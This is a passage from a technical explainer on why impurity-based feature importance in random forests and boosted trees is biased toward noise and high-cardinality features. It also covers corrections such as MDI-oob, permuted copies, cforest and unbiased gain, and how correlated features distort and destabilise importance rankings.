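The coin allows only one split. The patient with label 80 always shares a side with one other patient, so the two sides average 40 and 0 and the gain is 400 per patient. The random number puts the patients in a random order and allows three cuts. If the patient with label 80 comes first or last, a cut can isolate that patient and remove all the variance. Otherwise, the best cut is in the middle.

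| Feature | Possible splits | Best gain at the root | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever or Cough | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Random number | 3 | 1,200 or 400, equally likely | 800 |

In half of all cases, the tree would split on the random number, fit all four labels perfectly and never test for a symptom.

A real feature's advantage over noise grows with the number of patients at the node. If you fix a split on a noise feature in advance, its expected gain, summed over the examples at the node, equals the variance of the labels there. Zhang and colleagues derive this for boosting, with their usual factor of one half. At a node with 4,000 patients, the coin would gain about 1,200 in total and Fever about 1.6 million. Because only the real feature's gain shrinks with the node, noise comes closest to matching the gain of real features in the small nodes near the leaves.

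Suppose all the features are noise and the algorithm can choose the threshold. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that, as the number of examples grows, the best total gain of a feature with a fixed number of categories stays bounded, while that of a continuous feature grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The probability that the root splits on a continuous feature therefore approaches 1.

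They also found a bias against binary features that do carry information. In their example, the label is $X + Z + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ is binary, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and each has a variance of 1. A tree grown until every leaf is pure removes all the variance, including the noise variance, and all of that reduction counts as gain for $X$ or $Z$. The tree can split on $Z$ only once per path, so splits on $X$ remove the rest. With enough data, $X$ gets two thirds of the gain and $Z$ one third, although they affect the label equally.

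### The experiments of Strobl and colleagues

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) gave the best-known demonstration of the bias in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They simulated data sets of 120 examples with two classes and five features. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. $K$ categories can be divided into two groups in $2^{K-1}-1$ ways, so the four categorical features allow up to 1, 7, 511 and 524,287 splits.

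In the null design, no feature was related to the class. In the power design, only the feature with two categories was. At the strongest setting, the probability of one class was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. They ran each design 1,000 times and compared three measures in ordinary random forests:

- Split counts were higher for noise features with more categories. In the power design, they failed to identify the informative feature.
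- Gini importance, which is MDI with the Gini index, was even more biased. The informative feature scored only slightly higher than it had in the null design.
- Permutation importance measures how much accuracy on out-of-bag examples falls after shuffling a feature's values. Noise features averaged about 0, but the scores of those with many categories varied so much that one of them could come first in a single run.

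They recommended cforest, a different kind of forest made of conditional inference trees. At each node, the algorithm tests each feature's association with the label, accounting for how many categories the feature has. It picks the feature with the most significant result and only then looks for a threshold. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) uses the same two steps, with a permutation test to choose the feature.

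At the strongest setting, permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 92.8% of runs with ordinary forests and 99.4% with cforest. At the weakest setting, where the probabilities were 45% and 55%, it did so in 19.4% and 37.0% of runs, respectively. A random guess among five features would be right 20% of the time. Cforest also predicted better. At the strongest setting, it misclassified 33.8% of new cases, compared with 40.3% for ordinary forests and a theoretical minimum of 30%.

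Cforest gave these results with subsamples drawn without replacement. With bootstrap samples, it was still biased towards noise features with many categories, because the repeated and missing examples in a bootstrap sample exaggerate chance differences between categories. Strobl and colleagues showed this by testing noise features for an association with the class. On the original data, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for noise. On bootstrap samples, they shifted towards 0, which makes noise look significant, and the shift was larger for features with more categories. Subsampling did not remove the bias from Gini importance in ordinary forests, because the choice of splits in those forests is itself biased.

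### Why deep trees give noise more gain

Li and colleagues proved a bound on the total gain of noise features. Let $G_0(T)$ be the sum of their MDI scores in a tree $T$. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ features, and consider all trees that are at most $d$ levels deep and have at least $m$ examples in every leaf. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_T G_0(T)\Big] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

for some constant $C$. Because the maximum covers every such tree, the bound holds however the algorithm chooses its splits. The proof counts the nodes that could occur:

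1. A node is a box in the space of features. A node at depth $d$ has thresholds on at most $d$ features, and only the position of each threshold among the training examples matters. There are therefore at most about $(np)^d$ different boxes.
2. Take one box with $N \ge m$ examples. The probability that a split on a given noise feature lowers its variance by more than $m\delta/N$ is at most about $n e^{-\delta m/c}$, where $c$ is a constant.
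3. Adding up these probabilities over all boxes and noise features gives at most about $(np)^{d+1}e^{-\delta m/c}$. This becomes small once $\delta$ is well above $c\,d\log(np)/m$.
4. If no box has such a split, each split on a noise feature adds at most $\frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{m\delta}{N} = \frac{m\delta}{n}$ to $G_0$. The tree has at most $n/m$ leaves, and fewer splits than leaves, so $G_0$ is at most $\delta$.

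Greater depth can increase the gain of noise features because a deeper tree has more possible boxes, some of which look informative by chance. Smaller leaves can also increase it, since averages over fewer examples vary more. If every feature has a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ becomes $\log p$, which fits the finding that continuous noise features get more gain than those with few categories.

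The bound shows how the bias scales, but not how large it is. In the proof, $C$ is at least 512 for noise with a variance of 1, so the bound exceeds the noise variance unless the leaves hold thousands of examples. The proof also requires noise features to be independent of the relevant ones, which is often not true of real data.

Two facts support the conclusion that deep trees are worse, which an upper bound alone can't prove. No split has negative gain, so growing a tree further never lowers a feature's MDI. And if the labels are pure noise and the tree grows until each leaf holds one example, the noise features' gains add up to the entire variance of the labels. In a simulation with 200 examples and features like Strobl's, the noise features' gain fell sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

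Random forests are especially likely to give gain to uninformative features because they normally use deep trees. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper noted that scikit-learn's forests had no depth limit by default, while its boosted models stopped at depth 3. Li and colleagues suggest using larger leaves or counting only the gain from the upper levels of each tree.

### What a corrected score means

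The gain of a noise feature is calculated correctly. If a tree splits on the random number, its predictions depend on that number, and a new patient may get a score of 80 because of it. Several of the corrections below leave the model unchanged and measure how much a feature helps on new data. A corrected score near 0 then means that the feature doesn't help predict the label, but the model may still use it. Explaining a patient's score of 80 still requires a method that describes the model as it is, such as path contributions or Shapley values.

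### Subtracting the gain of a permuted copy

One correction estimates how much gain a feature gets from noise alone and subtracts it. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, trace it to work by Sandri and Zuccolotto in 2008, which Nembrini and colleagues made faster in 2018. The method gives each feature a copy with its values shuffled among the examples. The copy has the same number of possible thresholds but no relation to the label. The difference is called the actual impurity reduction:

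$$\mathrm{AIR}_j = \mathrm{MDI}(x_j) - \mathrm{MDI}(\text{shuffled copy of } x_j)$$

In the four-patient example, the random number and its copy both have an average root gain of 800, so the difference between them averages 0. In any one run, though, each has a gain of either 1,200 or 400, so the difference can be 800 or −800. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters.

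The original method needs an extra set of features and repeated runs. According to Li and colleagues, the 2018 version adds almost no training time. But shuffling also breaks a feature's correlations with other features, so the shuffled copy may not face the same competition for splits as the original feature.

### Scoring splits on out-of-bag examples

Another approach is to choose splits on the training examples and score them on the out-of-bag ones. Just recalculating each split's impurity on the out-of-bag examples doesn't work, because that also recalculates the node averages. Each node is again fitted to the examples used to score it, so the gain still can't be negative.

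Li and colleagues instead keep the node values from training. Their measure, MDI-oob, uses the identity that MDI is the average product of path contributions and labels, but takes that average over the $n'$ out-of-bag examples:

$$\text{MDI-oob}_j = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i\ \text{out of bag}} \phi_j(x_i)\,y_i$$

In the four-patient example, a split on the coin contributes +20 on one side and −20 on the other. New patients have an average label of 20 on both sides, so if half get heads and half get tails, the products of contribution and label average 0.

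For numerical labels, Zhou and Hooker add a split's ordinary gain to its gain on out-of-bag examples. The second gain is how much the split reduces squared error on those examples when each node predicts its training average. The coin split has a training gain of 400. For new patients, predicting 20 for everyone gives an average squared error of 1,200. The split predicts 40 or 0 instead, each 20 points from the true average, so the error rises to 1,600. The second gain is therefore −400, and the sum is 0. The cut on the random number that isolates one patient has gains of 1,200 and −1,200, which also sum to 0. With plenty of data, a useful feature has a similar gain on both sets, so its score is about twice its ordinary gain.

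For classification, they replace the Gini index by

$$1 - \sum_k p_k\,p'_k$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the shares of class $k$ among the node's training and out-of-bag examples. They proved that a feature's expected score is 0 if it is independent of the label in every region of the feature space. They object that MDI-oob has no such guarantee and only reduces the bias.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 50 features, each with a different number of values. The five relevant features had few values, which is the hardest case for MDI. They also tested the methods on measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with simulated labels. The table shows the results for trees with a minimum leaf size of 1. The score is the probability that a relevant feature ranks above a noise feature, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

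| Method | Simulated, classes | Simulated, numbers | Genome, classes | Genome, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Impurity recalculated out of bag | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Permuted copy | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Cforest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
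| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

On the simulated data, MDI did much worse than chance because it consistently ranked the noise features above the informative ones. With numerical labels, even the best corrections did only slightly better than chance. The noise in that simulation had 100 times the variance of the signal, and a method can remove the bias and still fail to detect a signal that weak.

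Fitting the training labels doesn't raise a feature's permutation importance either, and the method works for any kind of model. But it needs new predictions for every feature, and it did poorly in three of these four tests because shuffling a weak feature hardly changes the accuracy.

Zhou and Hooker also added a column of random numbers to census data on 5,000 people and trained a forest to predict who earned more than $50,000. Ordinary gain ranked the random column third of 14 features, while cforest, the permuted-copy correction and their own method all gave it a score close to 0.

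Scoring on out-of-bag examples takes little compute. MDI-oob took about 3.8 seconds in plain Python, while training the forest took 1.4 seconds with scikit-learn's faster compiled code. The main limitation is that the scoring doesn't improve the forest, which still contains all the splits on noise.

Some corrected scores are negative, and setting them to 0 would bring back part of the bias. If a noise feature's score is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing negative values with 0 raises its average to about $0.4\sigma$. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) uses this truncation to choose between candidate features, on the grounds that it raises all their scores by a similar amount. That reasoning doesn't apply when some features' scores vary more than others, as happens when some features have many more categories.

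### Cross-validated splits in boosting

Boosted models show the bias even when their trees are shallow. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, simulated 6,000 examples with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. No feature was related to the class. With 100 trees of depth 3, the two features with the most categories got almost 90% of the gain in both LightGBM and a standard boosted model.

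One way to remove the bias is to change how a tree chooses its splits. At each node, the algorithm divides the examples into five parts. For each feature, it finds the best split on four parts, measures the error on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. It picks the feature with the lowest average error and then uses all the node's examples to set the threshold. If even the best feature's error is higher than the impurity before the split, the node becomes a leaf. In an experiment where all the features were noise, every feature's gain was 0.

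In a second simulation, the feature with 10 categories changed the probability of one class from 30% to 70%. It got the following shares of the total importance:

| Model | Share for the informative feature |
|---|---|
| Standard boosting | 37% |
| LightGBM | 42% |
| CatBoost, with its own default measure | 91% |
| Cross-validated splits | 99.5% |

The bias can also harm predictions. In a data set from Amazon, the task is to predict whether an employee should get access to a resource, and one feature is the resource's ID, which has 7,518 categories. LightGBM and standard boosting gave this feature high importance but predicted better without it.

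The method needs five searches per feature at every node, and you have to train a new model to use it. Its accuracy was generally competitive, but its error was about 7% higher than LightGBM's on the bike rental data. The importance scores still use training gain, so a noise feature that passes the cross-validation by chance gets a positive score.

### Unbiased gain

Zhang and colleagues correct the gain of a boosted model after training, using validation examples that the trees have not seen. In XGBoost's formula, each node contributes $G^2/H$, where $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss. Squaring $G$ turns random errors in either direction into a positive amount. They therefore multiply the training sum $G$ by a ratio $r = G'/H'$ calculated from the validation examples:

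$$\text{unbiased gain} = \frac{1}{2n}\left[G_L r_L + G_R r_R - G\,r\right]$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the two children. For a noise feature, the three ratios have the same expected value. Since $G_L + G_R = G$, the expected gain is 0. This works only if all three ratios use the same number of validation examples, because the expected value of such a ratio can depend on how many there are. The method therefore draws as many examples from the parent and the larger child as there are in the smaller child, which wastes data when a split is uneven.

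In one test, a binary feature had a small effect on the label, while a six-category feature and a continuous feature had none. Ordinary gain ranked both noise features above the binary one, while unbiased gain ranked the binary feature first and gave the others 0 on average. In another test, on 14 real data sets with more than 30 features each, the model was retrained on only the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features. On average, selecting features by unbiased gain gave better results than selecting them by ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP.

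They also built a boosting method, UnbiasedGBM, that uses held-out data during training. It uses one third of the data to find each feature's best threshold, another third to choose the feature, and the last third to decide whether to split at all. On 60 data sets, its average rank was 1.72 among four methods, ahead of CatBoost (2.43), LightGBM (2.85) and XGBoost (3.00). The benefit of held-out data evidently outweighed the loss of data for setting thresholds on these data sets, all of which had been fairly difficult for LightGBM.

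### MDI+

MDI+, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, extends the interpretation of MDI as an R². Like the local version by Liang and colleagues, it replaces the averages in each tree with a penalized regression on the tree's splits and the original features, with out-of-bag examples included. To score a feature, it replaces all columns that don't involve that feature with their averages, predicts the label, and measures how well the predictions match the true labels, using R² or another measure. The feature's score is the average over all trees. A split that fits only noise in the training examples is less useful once the regression includes out-of-bag examples, and the penalty shrinks its coefficient further. According to *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025), the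 framework gives ordinary MDI when applied to an ordinary forest.

MDI+ requires a regression for every tree and several choices that can change the ranking, including the type of regression and the measure of fit. Its scores also describe the refitted model instead of the original forest. If no tree splits on a feature, MDI+ can't measure its importance and assigns it a score of minus infinity.

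### Adding noise to categories

Li and Melikechi's remedy works with any software. They add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to each categorical value before training, so that every feature has as many possible thresholds as a continuous one. In the four-patient example, this raises the coin's average gain from 400 to 800, the same as the random-number feature's. The method reduces the advantage of features with more possible thresholds, but noise still receives gain.

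They developed it after noticing that forests ranked cancer stage too low as a predictor of survival. In data on 306 patients with bladder cancer, stage had a median rank of 36 among 425 features over 50 runs of an ordinary forest. With added noise, stage ranked first, compared with 2.5 for Zhou and Hooker's method and 40.5 for cforest. This is good evidence because medical knowledge supports a high rank for stage, though it is only one feature.

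In simulations with 25 binary and 25 continuous features, adding noise raised the probability that a relevant feature ranked above an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest design. It didn't help XGBoost, for which the probability went from 0.86 to 0.84. Predictions barely changed on 51 real data sets. But the trees can split patients with the same stage by the random number added to the stage value, which puts meaningless tests on those patients' decision paths.

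### Shapley values and current software

Average Shapley values have the same bias because they describe a model that uses the noise. In Adler and Painsky's second simulation, the informative feature received only 55% of the importance by this measure in LightGBM. Loecher attributes the bias to the use of training examples and suggests a remedy. The method in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) lowers the scores of features whose importance is unstable, which reduces the bias but, by the paper's own account, may not remove it.

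R users have the most choice. The ranger package includes the permuted-copy correction, and party and partykit provide cforest. The tree.interpreter package calculates MDI-oob, as its page *Debiased Mean Decrease in Impurity* explains, and Loecher's *rfVarImpOOB* offers other out-of-bag scores. In Python, scikit-learn's default forest scores still had the bias in Li and Melikechi's tests in September 2026. scikit-tree's *Oblique Random Forests* cites Li and colleagues' approach but describes its scores as essentially the same as scikit-learn's, so it isn't clear whether they are corrected. The methods for boosting are available as research code.

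Without any of these packages, you can add a shuffled copy of each feature to the data, train the model several times and check which features consistently get more gain than their copies. This is fairer than comparing every feature with one column of random numbers, which has more possible thresholds than any yes/no feature.

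## When correlated features compete for the same split

Gain overstates the importance of noise features, but it can also understate that of useful ones. When several features would split a node almost equally well, the tree uses only one of them. That feature gets all the gain from the split, and the others get none. This effect is called masking, and Louppe and colleagues measured it in greedy trees for clock digits. Gain doesn't count surrogate splits, which are unused splits that would send nearly the same examples left and right as the chosen one. A score near 0 can therefore mean that a feature is useless or that the tree used a similar one instead.

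### Two identical columns

Suppose a second nurse also records whether each patient in tree A's data has a cough, and the two nurses always agree. The tree tests Fever first, as before. Among patients with a fever, a split on either cough column has a gain of 800, averaged over all patients. The software picks one column, perhaps by its position in the table, and that column gets the full 800. The other gets 0 because, after the split, all patients in a branch have the same value in both columns, so the second column can't divide them further.

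The 0 correctly describes this tree, because changing only the unused column doesn't change the tree's output. But it would be wrong to conclude that the second nurse's records are unrelated to the risk.

In a random forest, different trees use different columns. Suppose each node draws one feature at random, and draws again if that feature can't split the node. Averaged over many trees, tree A's data then give these gains:

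| Number of cough columns | Fever | All cough columns together | Each cough column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 667 | 533 | 267 |
| 4 | 720 | 480 | 120 |

With two cough columns, each gets less than half of the original 600, because they split a smaller total. The extra column makes a cough test at the root more likely, so Fever is more often tested second, and the symptom tested second gets the credit for the combination. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in real data, where features correlated with many others tend to get low scores.

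In the boosted version of tree A, Cough had a total gain of about 4,211 over 50 trees. If the Cough column is duplicated and ties are always broken the same way, one copy gets all of that gain. If each tree can use only a random sample of the columns, the copies get similar shares. Every step weakens the link between the residuals and both copies by the same amount, so the copy that isn't used first is at no disadvantage later.

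### More credit for a pair, less for each member of a group

Features that are correlated but not identical can get more credit than independent ones. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analyzed the label

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \alpha X_3 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. $X_3$ is independent of the other two. To make $X_1$ and $X_2$ correlated, divide the range into $2^\beta$ equal sections and let both features always fall in the same section, but vary independently within it. Their correlation is $1 - 1/4^\beta$, which is about 0.94 with four sections.

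A split on $X_1$ at 0.5 then also separates low values of $X_2$ from high ones. The average of $X_1 + X_2$ is 0.5 on one side and 1.5 on the other, so the gain is 1/4 per example. If $\alpha = 1$, a split on $X_3$ has a gain of only 1/16. $X_3$ can be chosen for the root split only if its coefficient is at least 2, even though $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a coefficient of 1.

Scornet proved that with deep trees and enough data, the gains of $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to the variance of $X_1 + X_2$. With four sections this is 0.323, compared with 0.167 if the two features were independent. But nothing determines how the pair divides this total. Until a tree has separated the four sections, a split on $X_1$ is exactly as good as one on $X_2$, so one tree may use only $X_1$ for this and another only $X_2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the gains per example are:

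| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that separates the sections with $X_1$ | 0.318 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Tree that separates the sections with $X_2$ | 0.005 | 0.318 | 0.083 |
| Any tree, if all features were independent | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The first two trees fit equally well, but $X_1$ gets about 60 times as much gain as $X_2$ in one, and the reverse is true in the other. Averaged over both trees, each correlated feature gets almost twice as much gain as $X_3$. $X_1$ is a better predictor of $Y$ than $X_3$ because it also roughly predicts $X_2$, but raising $X_1$ alone changes $Y$ no more than raising $X_3$ by the same amount. If the correlation were negative, or if the two coefficients had opposite signs, the pair would get less gain than two independent features.

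This seems to contradict the finding that members of large groups get low scores. The difference is that in Scornet's model each feature has its own effect, so a second feature adds to the total. Often the features in a group are several measurements of one thing. Suppose the label depends on the average of $m$ features, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two. If the group is independent of all other features and doesn't interact with them, its total gain approaches the variance of that average:

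$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the total importance falls only from 1 for a single feature to 0.92 for a group of five, but the five features average just 0.18 each. A feature in a large correlated group can therefore rank below an independent feature that matters much less than the group does.

### Correlated features in the first splits

Correlation can also bring in features that have no effect at all. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a label that is a weighted sum of twelve features plus a little noise. The first four features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the other eight are independent. The last column of this table follows from the coefficients and the correlations:

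| Feature | Correlated with others? | Coefficient | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Yes | 5 | 11.3 |
| $X_3$ | Yes | 2 | 11.0 |
| $X_4$ | Yes | 0 | 10.8 |
| $X_5$ and $X_6$ | No | −5 | −5 |
| $X_7$ | No | −2 | −2 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | No | 0 | 0 |

$X_4$ has no effect of its own, but its covariance with the label is more than twice the size of $X_5$'s, because patients with a high $X_4$ usually have high values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. At the root, a tree evaluates each feature on its own, so $X_4$ looks like the better choice.

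Strobl and colleagues grew forests with cforest, their earlier remedy for the bias towards features with many categories. When nodes could choose among several features, $X_3$ and $X_4$ appeared in the first split less often than $X_1$ and $X_2$ but more often than $X_5$ and $X_6$. Over all splits, they lost most of this advantage, since $X_4$ adds little once a tree has split on $X_1$. But a branch doesn't always contain a split on $X_1$ or $X_2$, so the forests still used $X_3$ and $X_4$ more often than $X_7$ and $X_8$, which have coefficients of similar size. $X_4$ therefore gets credit that belongs to $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is the reverse of masking.

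### How much rankings change after retraining

If the choice between correlated features is partly arbitrary, retraining the model should change their ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested this on simulated data with 5,000 examples and 50 features in ten groups of five. The label was a weighted sum of the groups' averages plus noise, so all five features in a group mattered equally. They repeated the experiment 50 times with new data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the 50 rankings. They scored importance by the average absolute Shapley value from interventional TreeSHAP, not by gain.

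They compared three main ways of getting a ranking:

- One large XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees.
- A tuned model, the best of 30 models with different settings, which is how most people would do it.
- DASH, their own method. It trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those that predict well, picks up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their Shapley values.

| Correlation within groups | One large model | Tuned model | DASH |
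|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.972 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.977 |

Averaging 30 models that differed only in their random seeds also gave a stability of 0.977 at a correlation of 0.9.

All these numbers look high because stability mostly reflects the order of the groups. If the ten groups always came in the same order and the order within each group were random, stability would still be 0.990. Lower values mean that features also changed places with members of other groups. Comparing the top five features between runs is more informative, since these should always be the five members of the strongest group. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between two runs was 0.43 for the large model, 0.55 for the tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

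The differences were much larger on real breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of the 30 cell measurements have absolute correlations above 0.9. This time the data stayed the same and only the training was repeated. Stability was 0.376 for the tuned model, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. Some of the tuned model's instability probably comes from the tuning, because a different setting can come out best each time. Choosing the best of 200 settings instead of 30 lowered its stability to 0.339. On housing data with weaker correlations, DASH's advantage was only 0.009 and not statistically significant.

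DASH also did better than the tuned model on the study's accuracy score, which compares each ranking with a "true" importance that is the same for all five features in a group. A model that uses only one of the five can predict just as well, but an explanation that correctly credits only that feature gets a lower score. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement with their choice to treat the five as equally important, and is not independent evidence for their method.

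### Whether an early choice reinforces itself

They attribute the instability of boosted models to what they call first-mover bias. In this account, the feature in a group that happens to be used first keeps a slight advantage in the residuals, so later trees choose it again and the advantage grows. In their simulations, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose as a single model grew more trees.

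A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose the label is $A + B$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Each boosting step fits a straight line to one feature, choosing the one with the larger covariance with the residual $r$. At the start, both covariances are $1+\rho$. A first step on $A$ with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta(1+\rho)A$ from the label, which leaves

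$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, A) = (1+\rho)(1-\eta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r, B) = (1+\rho)(1-\eta\rho)$$

Since $\rho$ is less than 1, the covariance with $B$ is now larger than the covariance with $A$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the values are 1.710 for $A$ and 1.729 for $B$, so the next step uses $B$. Choosing $A$ early therefore favors $B$ later, and the two features end up with similar credit.

The study's Appendix F gets the opposite result by assuming that the label is $A$ plus noise, so $B$ has no effect of its own. After a step on $A$, the covariances are $1-\eta$ for $A$ and $\rho(1-\eta)$ for $B$. Gain is proportional to the square of the covariance, so $A$'s gain is $1/\rho^2$ times $B$'s, or 1.23 when $\rho = 0.9$. But this ratio was the same before the first step, when the covariances were 1 and $\rho$. $A$ has the higher gain because it is the only feature that affects the label,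 not because it was used first. If the first step had used $B$, the covariances would be $1-\eta\rho^2$ for $A$ and $\rho(1-\eta)$ for $B$, or 0.919 and 0.810, so the next step would use $A$.

The appendix acknowledges that when both features matter equally, linear boosting alternates between them and importance doesn't concentrate in one of them. It suggests that real XGBoost models behave differently because they use thresholds, because a split at the root affects which features are useful below it, and because each tree can use only some of the columns. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately.

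The comparison with the large model doesn't establish the cause either. Even with no correlation, its stability was 0.018 lower than DASH's, almost half the gap of 0.039 at a correlation of 0.9. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.733 compared with 0.591. And averaging over independent models evens out random differences between them, whatever their cause. The experiments are good evidence that a single boosted model gives unstable rankings when features are highly correlated, but not that an early choice reinforces itself.

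### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no method can fully solve the problem. They consider three properties that a ranking of features could have:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
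- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

The theorem says that no ranking of correlated features has all three. The proof is short:

1. For two features in a correlated group, say Fever and Cough, there are two models that disagree. The first gives Fever the higher score, and the second gives it to Cough.
2. A complete ranking has to place one above the other. Suppose it places Fever above Cough.
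3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it also places Fever above Cough for the second model.
4. A faithful ranking places Cough above Fever for the second model, which contradicts step 3.

If the ranking puts Cough first instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model. A computer check in the proof language Lean confirms the argument.

Only the first step, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is an assumption about models and data. They justify it by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model produces a new model that predicts equally well on average but has the two importance scores swapped.

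Gain can depend on split order even when features are uncorrelated. Fever and Cough are uncorrelated in tree A's data, but their gains of 400 and 800 swap if the tree tests Cough first. The outputs and the interventional Shapley values stay the same. Whether the first step holds therefore depends on the importance measure as well as the data.

The symmetry argument also requires the two features to have exactly equal effects. If one has a larger effect, all the models may agree on the order. It isn't clear how large the difference has to be, because the paper's results conflict. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, pairs of models disagreed about the order 48% of the time. In another with the same correlation and difference, they never disagreed.

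How much the theorem matters depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to learn which symptoms are related to a disease needs a ranking that doesn't change with the random seed. But a ranking used to explain one deployed model only has to be faithful to that model, so it doesn't matter if a different model ranks the features differently.

The paper's credit example mixes these two purposes. Income and debt-to-income ratio are often highly correlated, so two models trained on the same data can give a rejected applicant different main reasons. In a simulation, the reasons changed between models in 28% of cases at a correlation of 0.9, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 20% at 0.3. The paper recommends averaging over 25 models and naming both factors. But a rejection notice is supposed to explain one model's decision, and the average may include a factor that this model hardly used.

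### The ratio for boosted models

The paper also makes a numerical claim, which needs much stronger assumptions than the theorem does. It says that in a boosted model, the feature used first in a group gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of each other member. At a correlation of 0.9, that would be more than five times as much. The derivation assumes that

- a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits;
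- in a model with $T$ trees, the feature used first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and every other feature in its group gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$.

Dividing the two split counts gives the ratio. The Lean proof confirms that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but can't confirm that XGBoost satisfies them.

The split counts are based on the idea that once the model has used $A$, only a share $1-\rho^2$ of $B$'s variance is new information. This treats $A$'s information as used up for $B$ yet still available for $A$. But in the calculation for $A + B$, a step on $A$ reduced $A$'s covariance with the residual more than $B$'s. For larger groups, the counts can also total more than the number of splits available. Five features with a correlation of 0.9 would get $1.48T$ splits, but $T$ trees with one split each have only $T$.

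The measured ratios are quite different from the formula. These are the ratios of split counts in XGBoost models with 100 trees, a learning rate of 1 and groups of five features:

| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

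At high correlations, the formula predicts several times more concentration than is observed. It also misses the pattern for trees of depth 10, where the ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3. The paper corrects the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, with $\alpha$ fitted to the data, and describes the results as order-of-magnitude predictions. At a correlation of 0.95, the original formula is less accurate than that description suggests. These errors don't affect the theorem, because its proof doesn't use split counts.

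### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging works because the arbitrary choices differ between models and partly cancel. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two features, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To get their order right at least 95% of the time, you need about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For two measurements in the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cells, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. If $\Delta$ is 0, no number of models is enough.

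In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two single models disagreed about the order of correlated features 18.7% of the time, while two averages over 25 models disagreed 3.7% of the time. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because the instability comes from training. Averaging over seeds may not help if two columns are identical and ties are broken by a fixed rule, because changing the seed may never change which column the trees use. DASH makes such cases less likely by varying the settings and the available columns. It was also more stable when the label depended on the features in nonlinear ways, scoring 0.887 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.811 for a tuned model.

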